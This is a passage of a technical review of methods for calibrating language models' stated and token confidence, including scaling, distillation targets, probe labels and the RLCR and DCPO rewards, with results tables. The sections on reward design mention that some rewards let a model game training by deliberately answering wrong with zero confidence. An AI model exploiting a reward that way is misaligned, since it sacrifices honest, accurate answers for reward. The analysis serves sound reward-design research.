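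A probe should also be compared with the model's output probabilities. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did not, but the model answered "YES" every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, and the difference between the model's logits for "YES" and "NO" did so with an AUROC of 0.89. The probe's result alone therefore doesn't show that the knowledge was hidden from the output. The logit difference always favored "YES", but usually by less when the conclusion was invalid, and moving the threshold on that difference raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

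In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe's advantage over the logits shrank to less than 0.01. Villuri and colleagues also found that, when models wrote free-form answers, ten features of the visible text predicted correctness at least as well as the probes. Much of what a probe detects may therefore be missing from the model's statements but present in its token probabilities or wording. The two Gemma studies fit this explanation, since their correctness probes did no better than signals in the output.

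## Trials of recalibration and of supervised confidence targets

Developers can deal with poor calibration by converting the model's confidence scores into better ones, which leaves the model unchanged, or by training the model to state better numbers. Conversion takes little compute, but it can only use information already in the score. Training can add information from repeated sampling or from the network's activations, so its results depend heavily on where the target numbers come from.

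### Rescaling a stated number

Temperature scaling, which can repair the probabilities of answer letters, also works on a single stated confidence $c$. The formula converts $c$ to log-odds, divides by a temperature $T$, and converts back:

$$\hat c = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{logit}(c)}{T}\right), \qquad \mathrm{logit}(c) = \log\frac{c}{1-c}, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Platt scaling has a slope $a$ and an added constant $b$:

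$$\hat c = \sigma\big(a\,\mathrm{logit}(c) + b\big)$$

Researchers fit $T$, or $a$ and $b$, on graded questions. A temperature of 3 turns a stated 0.95 into 0.73, but no temperature can bring it below 0.5. Platt scaling can, because it adds the constant $b$. With $a = 1$ and $b = -4$, it turns 0.95 into 0.26.

In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) tested both on the stated confidence of eleven chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The questions came from ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA, and Shen used 200 from each to fit the corrections.

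| Model and questions | Accuracy | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, temperature | ECE, Platt | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, ARC | 0.255 | 0.687 | 0.262 | 0.030 | 0.516 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, TruthfulQA | 0.224 | 0.631 | 0.283 | 0.060 | 0.477 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TruthfulQA | 0.692 | 0.211 | 0.080 | 0.030 | 0.581 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, ARC | 0.918 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.655 |

If a model always states more than 50% confidence but is right less than half the time, its ECE after temperature scaling is still more than 0.5 minus its accuracy. For Gemma 3 1B on ARC, that lower bound is 0.245, and the measured ECE was 0.262. In eight of the 22 combinations of model and question set, the best temperature was at the top of the range that Shen searched. Platt scaling gave a lower ECE than temperature scaling in 15 combinations, but both methods slightly worsened the calibration of the one model that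 was already well calibrated.

Both formulas are strictly increasing (Platt scaling as long as $a$ is positive, as it was in every case here), so they preserve the ranking of answers by confidence, including ties, and can't change AUROC. Gemma's corrected score has a low ECE of 0.030, but its AUROC is only 0.516, so it gives little information beyond the fact that about a quarter of the answers are right. Isotonic regression fits a rising step function instead of a smooth curve, which creates new ties. In Shen's tests, it reduced the average number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3.

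Low AUROC limits what a user can do with the corrected scores. Shen looked for a confidence threshold above which the error rate was at most 20%, with 95% statistical assurance, and found one in only three combinations. Two were Qwen models on ARC that were accurate enough to answer nearly every question. The third, Qwen2.5 14B on TruthfulQA, answered 43.6% of the questions and got 14.2% of those wrong.

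The corrections also depend on the task. The best temperature for Qwen2.5 7B was 0.97 on ARC and 8.94 on TruthfulQA, so a developer would need graded questions for each new use.

### Borrowing the base model's confidence

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, use the base model as a reference for recalibrating the post-trained model, so they don't need graded questions. Both models answer the same multiple-choice questions, and the researchers keep only those on which both choose the same option. They then choose the temperature for the post-trained model that minimizes the KL divergence between the two models' option probabilities. They call the method disagreement-aware confidence alignment.

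A calibrated base model's confidence suits the post-trained model when both choose the same answer, because they are then right or wrong together. But if the base model chooses B and the post-trained model chooses C, the base model's confidence in B doesn't measure how likely C is to be correct. Suppose the models disagree on 20% of questions, and on those the base model is right 20% of the time and the post-trained model 60%. The post-trained model's overall accuracy is then higher by $0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.08$, so matching the base model's average confidence would leave it underconfident by 0.08.

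Disagreement also distorts the temperature. Suppose a question has two options, and the base model gives A a probability of 0.3 while the post-trained model gives it 0.95. No temperature can bring A below 0.5, so the closest match is an infinite temperature, and each such question pushes the shared temperature up. Luo and colleagues state this result for any number of options, provided the base model gives the post-trained model's top option less than an equal share. The result has exceptions when there are more than two options, for example when both models put most of their probability on the same two options but rank them differently.

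On MMLU, the method reduced the average ECE of Gemma 3 12B's chat version from 0.237 to 0.086, compared with 0.097 for a temperature fitted on a small set of graded questions. The reference can come from another company's model. With the base version of Gemma 3 12B as the reference, GPT-4o's ECE on MedMCQA fell from 0.212 to 0.070.

Luo and colleagues also corrected three checkpoints from one post-training pipeline that the research institute Ai2 applied to Llama 3.1 8B. The results are rare evidence of how individual training stages affect token confidence.

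| Training so far, tested on MedMCQA | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, corrected | Brier, uncorrected | Brier, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.149 | 0.046 | 0.237 | 0.213 |
| Then DPO | 0.251 | 0.054 | 0.282 | 0.212 |
| Then RLVR | 0.252 | 0.060 | 0.282 | 0.212 |

DPO raised ECE by ten percentage points, and RLVR hardly changed it. After correction, the Brier score was almost the same at every stage. If accuracy changed little, DPO inflated the probabilities without destroying much of the information in them.

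The method depends on a base model that is well calibrated on the task. It also fits a temperature on questions where the models agree, then applies it to questions where they disagree, which are probably harder.

Unlike Shen's formulas, a temperature applied to several options can change how questions rank by confidence. Suppose a model gives its choice 0.90 on one question, with the rest split evenly among three other options, and 0.88 on another, with the rest on one other option. A temperature of 2 turns these into 0.63 and 0.73. The order changes because the remaining probability is spread differently, and the temperature isn't fitted to produce this change.

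### Targets from sampled answers

To improve how well a model's stated confidence ranks its answers, developers have to change what the model writes. In *Uncertainty Distillation*, Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025) trained models to state their semantic confidence. They sampled 100 responses to each of 20,000 multiple-choice questions and computed each answer's share of the samples. They then used isotonic regression to convert the shares into probabilities of being correct, and labeled each answer with one of five phrases, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence". For example, if an answer appears in 60 of 100 samples, and answers with that share are right 45% of the time, its label is "medium confidence". They then fine-tuned the model on the labeled answers.

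| AUROC | Prompting alone | Token probability | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 0.548 | 0.644 | 0.743 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, SocialIQA | 0.545 | 0.531 | 0.784 |
| Ministral 8B, MMLU | 0.587 | 0.627 | 0.693 |
| Ministral 8B, SocialIQA | 0.539 | 0.600 | 0.632 |

Without the isotonic step, Llama's AUROC on SocialIQA (questions about social situations) was 0.680 instead of 0.784. Hager and colleagues report no ECE because the five phrases have no fixed numerical values.

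Accuracy was lower than with prompting alone in all four cases, by as much as eight percentage points for Llama on MMLU. One reason may be that low-confidence examples usually contain wrong answers, which the model also learns to imitate. In a smaller model, raising the limit on wrong answers per question from zero to three increased AUROC from 0.723 to 0.757 but lowered accuracy from 0.529 to 0.447.

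### A filter that removed the doubt

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried to avoid training Gemma 3 4B on wrong answers. Cacioli registered the method and success criteria before collecting any evaluation data. The model answered each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions ten times, and the number of correct answers set the confidence target for that question, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli planned to keep only questions on which the model's most common answer was right.

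The trial failed, with the AUROC of stated confidence falling from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. Nearly all of the 1,107 questions that the filter kept had high targets, so the model could fit the data by always stating 95%. In theory, a model should lose written doubt in this way when developers discard wrong answers.

Cacioli then repeated the training on all 2,000 questions, which was not part of the registered plan. AUROC rose to 0.774. A control run with the same targets shuffled among the questions reached only 0.501, so learning the format can't explain the gain. Accuracy still fell, to 49.7%.

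In practice, the retrained model stated only two confidence values. It stated 95% on half its answers, of which 77.1% were right, and 5% on the other half, of which 22.3% were right. Cacioli computed no calibration scores, but these figures imply an ECE of about 0.18 and a Brier score of about 0.21. The targets explain the two extremes, since the model had answered 85% of the training questions either always or never correctly. The result comes from one model and one training run.

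Training on only the stated confidence in incorrect responses can preserve a model's expressions of doubt without teaching it wrong answers. To prepare models for reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues trained them on reasoning and answers from correct responses only, but on stated confidence from all responses. These models were better calibrated than models trained only on correct responses, and their accuracy was close to that of the most accurate variant tested.

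### A scoring rule over confidence tokens

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, avoid repeated sampling. The model answers each question once, a grader marks the answer right ($y = 1$) or wrong ($y = 0$), and the loss covers every confidence number the model could have written. If $q_i$ is the model's probability of writing the number $i$ on a scale from 0 to $N$, the loss is

$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{N} q_i\left(y - \frac{i}{N}\right)^2$$

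For example, a model might give "90" a probability of 0.6 and "50" a probability of 0.4. If its answer is wrong, the loss is $0.6 \times 0.81 + 0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.586$. If it is right, the loss is $0.6 \times 0.01 + 0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.106$.

Each squared term is the Brier penalty for stating one number, so the expected loss is an average of expected Brier penalties, weighted by $q_i$. It is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number nearest to the answer's chance of being right. For example, a model that is right two times in three minimizes its expected loss by always writing 67%.

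The researchers trained three chat models on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts. The last two columns are averages over GSM8K, TriviaQA, StrategyQA and TruthfulQA, which were not in the training data.

| ECE | HotpotQA, before | HotpotQA, after | Unseen sets, before | Unseen sets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.480 | 0.041 | 0.226 | 0.125 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.631 | 0.421 | 0.315 | 0.254 |
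| Ministral 8B | 0.677 | 0.103 | 0.380 | 0.210 |

Average AUROC over all five sets rose for each model, to between 0.67 and 0.69. Accuracy fell in 12 of the 15 comparisons, usually by no more than three points. A proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee calibration, because it determines only the optimum and training can stop well short of that. After training, for example, Qwen's stated confidence on HotpotQA was still around 70%, although it got only 29% of the questions right.

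### Writing the student's success rate over the teacher's certainty

To keep a self-teacher's certainty out of the student's stated confidence, Zhang and colleagues propose calibration-aware on-policy distillation (CaOPD) in *The Illusion of Certainty*. For each training question, it works as follows:

1. The student answers the question $K$ times without the solution, and a checker grades the answers.
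2. The share of correct answers, $\hat\mu = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k$, becomes the confidence target, where $R_k$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The student writes a further response, and the procedure replaces its stated confidence with $\hat\mu$. It makes the same replacement in the example in the teacher's prompt.
4. The usual distillation loss compares the student and the teacher on the revised response.

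If the student answers eight times and gets grades of 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0 and 1, the target is $5/8 = 0.625$. Suppose the student's next response ends with "Confidence: 0.95" and the example in the teacher's prompt ends with "Confidence: 1.0". The method replaces both numbers with 0.625. With 0.625 in its prompt, the teacher should give that number a higher probability in the response, and the loss moves the student toward it. The reasoning comes before the number, so the student learns to solve problems in much the same way as before.

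A confidence target estimated from eight samples is noisy, with a standard error of about 0.17 if the student's true success rate is 0.6, though the errors partly cancel over many similar questions. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of samples, $K$, from 1 to 32 and found no effect on accuracy. Calibration was poor with few samples, but eight were enough.

The table compares ordinary self-distillation with the corrected version. The last column, calculated for this report, is the Brier score a model would get if it stated its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

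| Model, task and method | Accuracy | ECE | Overconfidence gap, corrected | Brier, corrected | Brier, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science, SDFT | 0.491 → 0.500 | 0.486 → 0.266 | −0.118 | 0.281 | 0.250 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use, SDFT | 0.676 → 0.706 | 0.321 → 0.228 | −0.007 | 0.242 | 0.208 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science, SDFT | 0.452 → 0.448 | 0.429 → 0.176 | +0.081 | 0.260 | 0.247 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use, SDFT | 0.676 → 0.721 | 0.304 → 0.177 | +0.170 | 0.186 | 0.201 |
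| Qwen3-8B, science, SDPO | 0.806 → 0.803 | 0.157 → 0.141 | −0.033 | 0.134 | 0.158 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use, SDPO | 0.662 → 0.709 | 0.298 → 0.133 | −0.057 | 0.164 | 0.206 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science, SDPO | 0.630 → 0.640 | 0.286 → 0.241 | +0.227 | 0.210 | 0.230 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use, SDPO | 0.680 → 0.676 | 0.314 → 0.180 | +0.110 | 0.197 | 0.219 |

ECE fell in all eight cases with almost no loss of accuracy, so the improvement came from changes in confidence. But some of the corrected models were still not well calibrated. In the first row, Qwen's mean confidence fell from 0.972 to 0.382, well below its accuracy of 0.500. Its ECE was more than twice this gap, so it was still overconfident on some answers and underconfident on others. In three of the four SDFT cases, a constant confidence would have had a better Brier score.

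The confidence numbers did become more informative. For Qwen on science with SDFT, the strict pairwise ranking score rose from 0.387 to 0.599. However, every response to a question gets the same target. If the student solves a problem in five of eight attempts, the three wrong responses also get a target of 0.625. The method therefore teaches a model which questions it tends to get right, but not which of its responses to a question are wrong.

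### Probe scores as training labels

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* takes its confidence targets from the model's activations. The study trained a linear probe on 10,000 TriviaQA questions to predict correctness from the activations just before the final answer. The reasoning models Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B then answered training questions 20 times each, and the probe's score replaced the stated confidence in every response, including any number in the reasoning. A judge model kept only responses whose wording fitted the new number. For example, one response named York instead of Glasgow as the first British city to be a European City of Culture, and the replacement lowered its stated confidence from 85 to 66.

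The researchers fine-tuned the base version of each model on 10,000 of these responses. In a variant, they gave each response the average probe score for its question. They compared both methods with other corrections on TriviaQA and on three unseen sets of factual questions.

| Qwen3-14B, stated confidence | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, unseen sets | AUROC, unseen sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
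| Platt scaling fitted on TriviaQA | 0.047 | 0.294 | 0.715 |
| Isotonic regression fitted on TriviaQA | 0.013 | 0.274 | 0.714 |
| Trained on sampled success rates | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| ConfTuner | 0.048 | 0.125 | 0.815 |
| Trained on probe scores | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Trained on average probe score per question | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 |

The model answered about 73% of the TriviaQA questions correctly but only about 26% of the unseen questions. Rescaling worked well on TriviaQA but much less well elsewhere, and it barely changed the ranking of answers. ConfTuner ranked answers best, though the researchers ran it only once. It trains only the final confidence number. Among responses that also included a confidence in the reasoning, the two numbers differed by more than 20 points in 28% of cases, compared with 0.1% after training on probe scores.

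The probe's scores made better labels than sampled success rates, even though the success rates were closer to the model's true accuracy on the training questions. To find out why, the researchers mixed the two. Labels that ranked the questions by probe score but took their values from the success rates gave an ECE of 0.145 on the unseen sets. Labels with the success rates' ranking and the probe's values gave 0.233, no better than success rates alone. The probe's ranking therefore accounts for most of the advantage. The researchers suggest that a student can learn this ranking because the probe's scores are computed from the model's own activations, whereas some differences in success rate are not reflected in the activations, so the student can only memorize them.

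The probe has the same weakness as CaOPD's target, since it mainly separates questions the model can answer from those it can't. Among responses to the same question, its AUROC was about 0.65, and picking the response with the highest score was hardly better than taking a majority vote.

### Beyond the training subject

The three unseen sets in that comparison all test factual recall, as TriviaQA does. Transfer to other kinds of task is weaker. The TriviaQA probe still ranked answers to mathematics problems usefully, but its scores no longer matched accuracy. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) trained confidence estimates on a model's activations in one domain and tested them in another. The gains in calibration were inconsistent when the estimates were transferred between factual recall, logic and mathematics.

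The other methods show similar limits. Li and colleagues' Llama had an ECE of 0.041 on HotpotQA when trained on HotpotQA, but 0.231 when trained on GSM8K's arithmetic problems. Cacioli's retrained Gemma had an AUROC of 0.774 on TriviaQA but only 0.616 on MMLU. Hager and colleagues left transfer to future work.

CaOPD reduced the harm to calibration from a change of task but did not remove it. Qwen3-8B trained on tool use and tested on chemistry had an ECE of 0.599 after ordinary SDFT and 0.358 after CaOPD. Further training on chemistry lowered the CaOPD model's ECE to 0.126, much lower than the 0.266 it reached when trained on chemistry alone. Either the earlier training helped or results vary considerably between runs.

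Errors that a model makes consistently remain a problem for all of these targets. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* also tested multiple-choice questions with the options in four orders. When the model chose the same wrong answer every time, every source of confidence, including the probe and the models trained on its scores, stayed between 0.65 and 0.89.

### Did token confidence change too?

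Disagreement-aware alignment corrects token confidence directly, and its temperature method also works on P(True). The method doesn't affect what the model writes about its certainty.

None of the trials that trained stated confidence measured token confidence both before and after training. Several used a token-based score from the original model as a baseline. For Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, the average probability of the answer tokens had a much lower AUROC than stated confidence (0.636 against 0.825). For Gemma 3 4B, the entropy of the first token had a higher AUROC than stated confidence (0.701 against 0.554). ConfTuner's stated confidence had about the same average AUROC as the original Llama model's P(True) (0.674 against 0.669) but a much lower ECE (0.108 against 0.343).

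Token confidence probably changed in some of these runs. Cacioli's model lost more than seven points of accuracy on TriviaQA, so training must have altered the probabilities of its answers. In CaOPD, the loss on the reasoning and answer tokens still comes from a teacher that is given the solution. If that teacher makes the student's answer probabilities too extreme, CaOPD does not correct them, and the student could state a realistic confidence of 60% while giving its answer a probability near 1.

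## Trials of rewards for calibrated confidence

Supervised methods and CaOPD give a model a confidence number to imitate. Reinforcement learning can instead let the model state its own number and reward it when that number is accurate. Ordinary RLVR rewards only the answer, and in most of the runs described earlier, stated confidence rose or stayed close to its ceiling. Several research groups have added a term for stated confidence to the reward. They agree that this term improves calibration but disagree about whether it makes the model's answers less accurate.

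### Why squared error rewards an honest number

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a model gets the lowest expected penalty by stating its true chance of being right. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right and states a confidence of $c$. The Brier penalty is $(1-c)^2$ if the answer is right and $c^2$ if it is wrong, so the expected penalty is

$$0.6(1-c)^2 + 0.4c^2$$

At $c = 0.6$, the expression equals $0.6 \times 0.16 + 0.4 \times 0.36 = 0.24$. Its slope is $2c - 1.2$, which is zero only at 0.6, so any other value of $c$ gives a larger penalty. The table compares this rule with the absolute error, which is not a proper rule.

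| Stated confidence | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected squared error | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Expected absolute error | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

Under absolute error, the model does best by claiming certainty.

Even a proper scoring rule is a bad reward on its own, because an honest attempt at this question receives an average penalty of 0.24, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 receives none.

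### RLCR: correctness minus squared error

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoid this problem by keeping the reward for correctness. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right and the model states $p$ honestly, the expected reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. An answer with a 60% chance earns 0.36, one with a 40% chance earns 0.16, and a deliberately wrong one earns 0. The best strategy is therefore to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability.

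This doesn't work with some proper rules, such as the logarithmic rule, whose penalty has no upper limit. With a 60% chance of being right, correctness minus the logarithmic penalty averages $0.6 - 0.67 = -0.07$, so a deliberately wrong answer would again earn more. Damani and colleagues prove that any bounded proper rule can work with a suitable weight. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) notes that Damani and colleagues also tested rewards that allow this kind of cheating, but showed no concrete evidence that models exploit it when trained for correctness and calibration together.

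The researchers trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and its confidence. One run used 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. They removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. A second run used 15,000 math problems. The last two columns show averages across five or six question sets outside the training subject.

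| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other sets | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: none | 0.397 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.533 | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: RLVR | 0.630 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.539 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: RLCR | 0.621 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.562 | 0.21 |
| Math: none | 0.561 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.478 | 0.45 |
| Math: RLVR | 0.729 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.525 | 0.49 |
| Math: RLCR | 0.727 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.509 | 0.25 |
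| Math: fine-tuning, then RLCR | 0.722 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.438 | 0.18 |

After RLVR on HotpotQA, accuracy and ECE sum to 1 and AUROC is 0.50, as they would if the model stated 100% confidence in every answer. RLCR removed nearly all of the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Its ECE of 0.03 makes it look somewhat better calibrated than it is, because the model can often detect that a relevant paragraph is missing. RLCR's Brier score was 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.235 that a constant confidence of 62.1% would give.

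Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from writing about uncertainty. The RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09 when the researchers told it to skip its uncertainty analysis, and the RLVR model's ECE fell only to 0.34 when they asked it to write one.

Two comparisons were less favorable to RLCR. On HotpotQA, the average probability of the RLVR model's answer tokens had a slightly higher AUROC (0.72) than RLCR's stated confidence, but it was poorly calibrated (ECE 0.36). On math, a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to grade the RLVR model's answers matched RLCR's ECE and ranked answers better (AUROC 0.78). RLCR was better calibrated than this grader on other subjects, and it needs only one model.

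For the last row of the table, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 500 examples with uncertainty analyses by DeepSeek-R1 before applying RLCR. The fine-tuning improved calibration but lowered accuracy on other subjects to 43.8%, below that of the untrained model.

### The claim of a gradient conflict

Ma and colleagues, whose GRPO run on mathematics appeared earlier, argue that a combined reward like RLCR's has to trade accuracy against calibration. They define the model's confidence on a question as an average over its possible responses, where $\phi(y)$ is the confidence attached to response $y$:

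$$\mathrm{Conf}(x) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\phi(y)$$

They then compare the direction of training that raises accuracy with the one that lowers a calibration loss $\ell$. Using a standard way of measuring angles between such directions, they find that the inner product is

$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\mathrm{Cov}(R, \phi)$$

where $R$ is 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one. A negative value means that the two directions conflict. The derivation depends on several assumptions:

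- The model is overconfident on the question, so lowering its confidence lowers the loss.
- Among responses to the same question, right ones tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones.
- Training can adjust the probability of each response freely.
- Accuracy stays fixed while the calibration loss changes.

The first two are plausible for many models, but the fourth is a serious limitation. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, and states 0.95 confidence when it is right and 0.90 when it is wrong. Its average confidence is 0.93, which is 0.33 too high. If training moves probability from wrong responses to right ones until 70% are right, average confidence rises to 0.935. Calibration is then worse relative to the old accuracy of 60%, but the gap relative to the new accuracy has narrowed to 0.235.

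If the calculation includes the change in accuracy, and the loss is the squared gap between confidence $c$ and accuracy $a$, the inner product becomes

$$2(c - a)\left[\mathrm{Var}(R) - \mathrm{Cov}(R, \phi)\right]$$

This is positive for an overconfident model, because the covariance can't exceed the variance when confidence lies between 0 and 1, so the two directions agree. RLCR's penalty behaves the same way in the example. It is 0.0025 for a right response and 0.81 for a wrong one, so more right responses mean a lower penalty. Even where two directions conflict, some update can usually improve both goals, so the conflict wouldn't contradict the theorem that RLCR's best solution is both accurate and calibrated.

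A more likely source of trouble is that GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, computed from the combined reward. If seven correct responses state a confidence of 0.9 and earn 0.99 each, an eighth that is also correct but states 0.1 earns only 0.19. Training then makes the eighth response's reasoning less likely, although only its stated confidence was wrong. When all eight responses are wrong, plain GRPO makes no update, but RLCR favors the reasoning in whichever response stated the lowest confidence.

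RLCR may also weaken the incentive to solve hard problems. If a model states the same confidence $c$ in all its responses to a question, a correct response earns $2c$ more reward than a wrong one. This difference is 1.8 at a confidence of 0.9 but only 0.2 at 0.1, compared with 1 in ordinary RLVR. GRPO offsets at least part of this effect by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards.

### DCPO: separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

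Ma and colleagues' remedy, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), splits each response at a marker. The tokens before it, which contain the reasoning and the answer, get an advantage based only on correctness. The tokens of the stated number get an advantage based on

$$-\left|c - \left(0.5\,\bar z + 0.5\,z\right)\right|$$

where $\bar z$ is the share of right responses in the group. If 60% of the group is right, the target is 0.8 for a right response and 0.3 for a wrong one. The group average makes the target less noisy, and the individual result keeps a difference between right and wrong responses.

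Ma and colleagues report that DCPO lowered the ECE of Qwen3-8B's stated confidence on five sets of math problems from 0.435 before training to 0.128. Accuracy was 60.8%, compared with 60.4% for GRPO when the model was not asked for its confidence. GRPO had an ECE of 0.372 and RLCR had 0.139, so DCPO's advantage over RLCR was mostly in accuracy. When the researchers combined the two rewards, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. This ablation is better evidence for separating the rewards than the proof is.

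Ma and colleagues' theorem on the optimum of DCPO's reward assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, but the reward uses absolute error, which isn't one. Suppose a model can't tell its right responses from its wrong ones on a question where 60% are right. Stating 0.6 gives an average error of $0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.24$, while stating 0.8 gives $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.20$, so the reward favors the overconfident number. On a question where 40% are right, it favors 0.2. A squared error with the same targets would favor 0.6 on the first question and 0.4 on the second.

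### What happened when others ran RLCR

Two later papers trained Qwen3-8B with both methods. Wang and colleagues used eight sets of math problems, and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* used seven sets of math problems and four sets of programming tasks. Each table cell gives the results for RLVR, RLCR and DCPO, in that order.

| Source and subject | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, math | 0.574 / 0.565 / 0.608 | 0.372 / 0.139 / 0.128 |
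| Ma and colleagues, code | 0.514 / 0.482 / 0.515 | 0.287 / 0.186 / 0.175 |
| Wang and colleagues, math | 0.642 / 0.653 / 0.647 | 0.315 / 0.145 / 0.122 |
| *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, math | 0.706 / 0.682 / 0.722 | 0.199 / 0.159 / 0.217 |
| *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, code | 0.581 / 0.553 / 0.576 | 0.182 / 0.075 / 0.153 |

RLCR lowered ECE in every row. It was 0.9 to 3.2 percentage points less accurate than RLVR in four rows and slightly more accurate in the other. The first row understates the possible loss of accuracy, because GRPO was three points more accurate without the request for a confidence. In Damani and colleagues' own runs, which used a different base model, RLCR was 0.2 to 0.9 points less accurate.

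In Ma and colleagues' math run, RLCR was less accurate than GRPO only on the hardest problems. With the same request for confidence, RLCR scored 32.8% on AIME 2024 and 24.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 40.0% and 28.3% for GRPO, but it scored one to three points higher on the three easier sets. This is consistent with RLCR's weaker incentive to answer correctly when confidence is low, though the AIME exams have few problems.

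Differences in training may explain why Wang and colleagues found no loss. They allowed responses of up to 8,192 tokens, compared with 3,000 in Ma and colleagues' runs. For RLCR and DCPO, they also dropped every group whose responses were all correct or all incorrect, which removes the updates in which confidence alone determines which reasoning is reinforced. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* allowed equally long responses in math and still found a loss, so length is probably not the whole explanation. No study has varied these choices one at a time.

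DCPO's results don't fully carry over either. It matched or beat RLVR's accuracy in four rows and fell half a point short in the fifth. But in the fourth row its ECE is higher than that of RLVR, which had no reward for calibration. *RL-ARC* (2026) introduces a reward that also uses confidence the model states during its reasoning, and is also meant to lose little accuracy.

### Stated confidence clusters before training begins

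A reward can only act on confidence values that the model states. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per math problem from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B before any further training. In all three models, fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and the stated values clustered on the same few high numbers whether the answer was right or wrong.

They show why this is hard to correct. If the model states the value $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the gradient for that value's logit is

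$$\pi_i\,(u_i - \bar u)$$

where $u_i$ is the expected reward for stating $c_i$ and $\bar u$ is the average over all values. Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being right. Stating 0.40 has an expected Brier penalty of 0.24 and stating 0.95 has one of 0.54. If the model states each value half the time, the gradient for 0.40 is about 0.076. If it states 0.40 only 2% of the time, the gradient is about 0.006, although 0.40 is just as good a choice as before. With eight responses per question, the model also usually won't state 0.40 even once.

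Wang and colleagues tracked three methods during training: RLCR, DCPO and CoCA, which has the model state its confidence before it answers. ECE fell from about 0.25 to 0.08–0.14, but AUROC also fell, from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. Across eight responses to a question, the models stated fewer than 5.3 different confidence values on average. Training had moved probability among a few common values, which corrected the average confidence without separating right answers from wrong ones.

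The final test results are less discouraging. RLCR's AUROC on math was 0.824, well above 0.719 for the untrained model and 0.732 for RLVR. The training and test figures may cover different questions, because the training runs left out groups of answers that were all right or all wrong. Easy and impossible problems are the simplest to rank, so the reward can improve ranking across a varied test even if it doesn't help on problems of medium difficulty.

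The RLCR model's confidence still fell too little on harder problems. Its accuracy was 39 percentage points lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its mean confidence was less than 10 points lower.

### CalibSFT: a wider range of numbers before reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues' solution, CalibSFT, is a stage of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times, and the procedure replaces the confidence in each response with

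$$c^* = 0.5\,q + 0.5\,z$$

where $q$ is the share of right responses to that question. If 30 of the 50 are right, right responses get a target of 0.80 and wrong ones get 0.30. The average target is $0.6 \times 0.80 + 0.4 \times 0.30 = 0.60$, which equals the success rate.

For this reason, a proper scoring rule applied to these targets would still be minimized at 0.60. But CalibSFT trains the model to imitate the digits. If the model can't tell right responses from wrong ones, it will learn to write 0.80 on 60% of them and 0.30 on the rest. The average is then correct, but each number is wrong for the group of responses that receives it.

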